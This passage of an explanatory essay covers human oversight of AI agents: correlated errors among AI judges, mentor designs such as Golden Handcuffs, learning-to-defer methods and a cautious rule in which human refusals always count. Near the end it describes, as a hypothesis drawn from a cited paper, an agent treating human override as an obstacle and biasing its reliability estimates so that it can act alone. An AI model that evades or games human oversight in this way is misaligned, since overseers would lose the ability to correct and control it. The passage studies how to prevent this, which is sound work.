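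- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5. Using judges from different model families, or with different prompts, did not eliminate the shared errors.

According to the general formula in *Odds Law* (2026), a panel of n members with correlation γ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters, which never exceeds 1/γ however large the panel grows. At the nine judges' correlation, that limit is about 2.6 independent voters. The paper also proves that if all the members have less than a 50% chance of being right in some situations, a majority vote gets those situations wrong no matter how many members vote.

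Unanimity is misleading for the same reason. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 66.

People may share fewer errors with a model than models share with one another. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. The errors of a three-person committee and a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models. The committee was right on 62.5% of the 3,957 items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Of the two, only the committee was right on 12.7% of the items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%.

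Both models were wrong on 22% of items, so a system that acted only when they agreed would act wrongly on at most 22%, against 34.7% for Sonnet alone. It would also stop on at least 28% of items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13%. The researchers chose tasks on which models do badly, so all these figures would be lower on ordinary work.

In the safety designs, agreement helps most against accidents, because two people are unlikely to slip at the same moment. But two people with the same training can easily share a wrong belief. In the earlier example, a Golden Handcuffs agent's mentors accidentally open the toxic vent seven or eight times in 750,000 actions. If two operators had to choose the same action, the chance of independent slips opening it would be about one in 13,000. But if a tenth of the openings come from something that misleads both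 operators, such as a wrong label on a valve, the expected number of openings is still 0.75. Adding a third or fourth operator who reads the same label would not lower it.

Designers have to arrange the mentors so that one person's slip is not enough, but in Golden Handcuffs as written, a slip by any one mentor counts. If two people must agree, and the valves stay as they are when they disagree, the pair could count as a single mentor under Cohen and Hutter's theorems, just as an operator with a default action can. This is an inference from their assumptions, as they did not study such pairs.

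Requiring mentors to agree means having two people on call instead of one, and it blocks more good actions. If each mentor independently and wrongly refuses 5% of good actions, requiring three to agree blocks 14% and requiring five blocks 23%. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of people diagnosing cancer from scans, compares the accuracy of three-person majority votes with the accuracy that independent errors would give. Designers can use the same comparison to check how far their own mentors share errors. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote should be right 89.6% of the time. A lower figure is a sign of shared errors.

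### Choosing whom to ask, and when

Estimates of reliability can still help to choose among mentors, because ranking people takes far less evidence than certifying them. Mou and colleagues suggest tracking each expert's accuracy separately and sending each case to whoever is currently doing best. Golden Handcuffs lets any mentor take over when its safety trigger fires, so designers could pick the most rested one without changing the proofs. The random trigger is less flexible because it draws mentors with preset probabilities.

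Stated confidence is a poor source for these estimates. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and human–AI pairing. An ideal router, which always picked whichever answer was right, would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The real routers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI, even when the best-performing routing rule was chosen afterwards for each combination. The researchers warn that routing by confidence may keep the model's confident errors away from human review.

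Showing mentors the AI's suggestions first did not solve the problem. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committee's accuracy was 20.6% when raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, compared with 36.7% without help. On detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, accuracy was 81.2% with help and 89.7% without it. These comparisons are observational, but they suggest that a mentor should answer before she sees what the agent would do. Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, would give a better estimate of her reliability than her confidence does, though they take up her time.

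When a system asks for help matters as much as whom it asks. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) extends learning to defer to treatments that unfold over many steps, where a late handover may come after the harm is irreversible. At each step, the system compares handing over now with letting the software carry on one more step, allowing for possible later handovers in both cases. It samples many plausible models of how the patient's condition may develop, and defers if handing over now is better by more than a fixed penalty c for deferring in more than a share τ of those models.

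If 30 of 100 sampled models favour handing over now, the system defers at τ = 0.2 and carries on at τ = 0.5. When τ is close to zero, a few bad scenarios are enough to make it defer, much as in Cohen and Hutter's worst-case reasoning. The resemblance is limited because Joshi and colleagues fit their models to records of past treatment, so a danger missing from the records is unlikely to carry much weight. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, by contrast, considers a model in which disaster follows for every event it can describe. Joshi and colleagues also assume that whoever takes over follows the recorded policy, though they say the framework can allow for uncertainty about the expert's actions.

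In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) tested two ways for a system to hand over part of a task, using route planning and news summaries. The system could either defer single pieces of its output or hand over everything from a certain point onward. Both gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than deferring the whole task. They designed the second option for experts who cannot fill in one piece at a time. A human mentor probably needs that option, because she has to find out what has been happening before she can act well. The safety trigger in Golden Handcuffs, however, passes control for one step at a time.

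Early and longer handovers take more of the mentor's time and give her more chances to make mistakes. Joshi and colleagues account for these drawbacks explicitly with a parameter, c, which they want people who know the risks to set.

### Doubt that only adds caution

Estimating the human's reliability becomes dangerous when a low estimate allows the agent to go ahead alone. Designers can prevent this by treating her refusals and approvals differently. Her refusal always counts, however tired or mistaken she seems, but her approval, or an action she proposes, counts only while she appears reliable. If she seems unreliable or does not answer, the agent asks someone else, waits or stops.

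No study has tested this rule as a whole. The closest published design is Overman and Bayati's game, in which the agent's action goes ahead if the agent asks while the human is not overseeing. The game therefore treats the human's absence as approval, whereas the cautious rule would treat it as refusal.

The cautious rule gives up the good that the agent could have done alone. In the earlier example, one proposal in 100 is harmful and each of the others brings a benefit of 1, so acting without the human is worthwhile only if the harm, H, is below 99. If H is 10, the cautious rule gives up an average benefit of 0.89 per proposal. If H is 1,000, it avoids an average loss of about 9.

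An agent could do this calculation itself and act alone whenever H is below 99, as the off-switch robot reasons. But the one-in-100 figure is the agent's own estimate, which is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. If the true rate there is one in ten, the break-even value of H falls to 9. At H = 50, the agent would expect to gain 0.49 by acting but would lose 4.1 on average. The rule makes sense where the harm is large or the agent's estimate is doubtful, but it would mostly be a nuisance for a choice between two flights.

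An agent may also have a reason to get around the rule. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as an obstacle to an agent's goal, whatever that goal is. It makes an exception for agents like the off-switch robot, which are rightly uncertain about their goal and learn it from humans. It also presents alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown, and notes that no result settles the matter. If Christiano is wrong, an agent that loses reward whenever it waits will tend to rate its human as reliable when she approves. Designers would then be wise to estimate reliability in a separate component that the agent's reward does not train.

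The cautious rule also works only if the agent can wait or stop safely, and San Francisco's ambulance crews found that a stationary car can be harmful. Joshi and colleagues' idea of deferring early might help in such cases, though this is again only an inference. The agent could check that a mentor is free before entering a situation it cannot safely leave, and stay out if nobody is. A surgical robot would confirm that a surgeon is available before the first cut, and a robotaxi would check the length of the queue before driving into a district without traffic lights.
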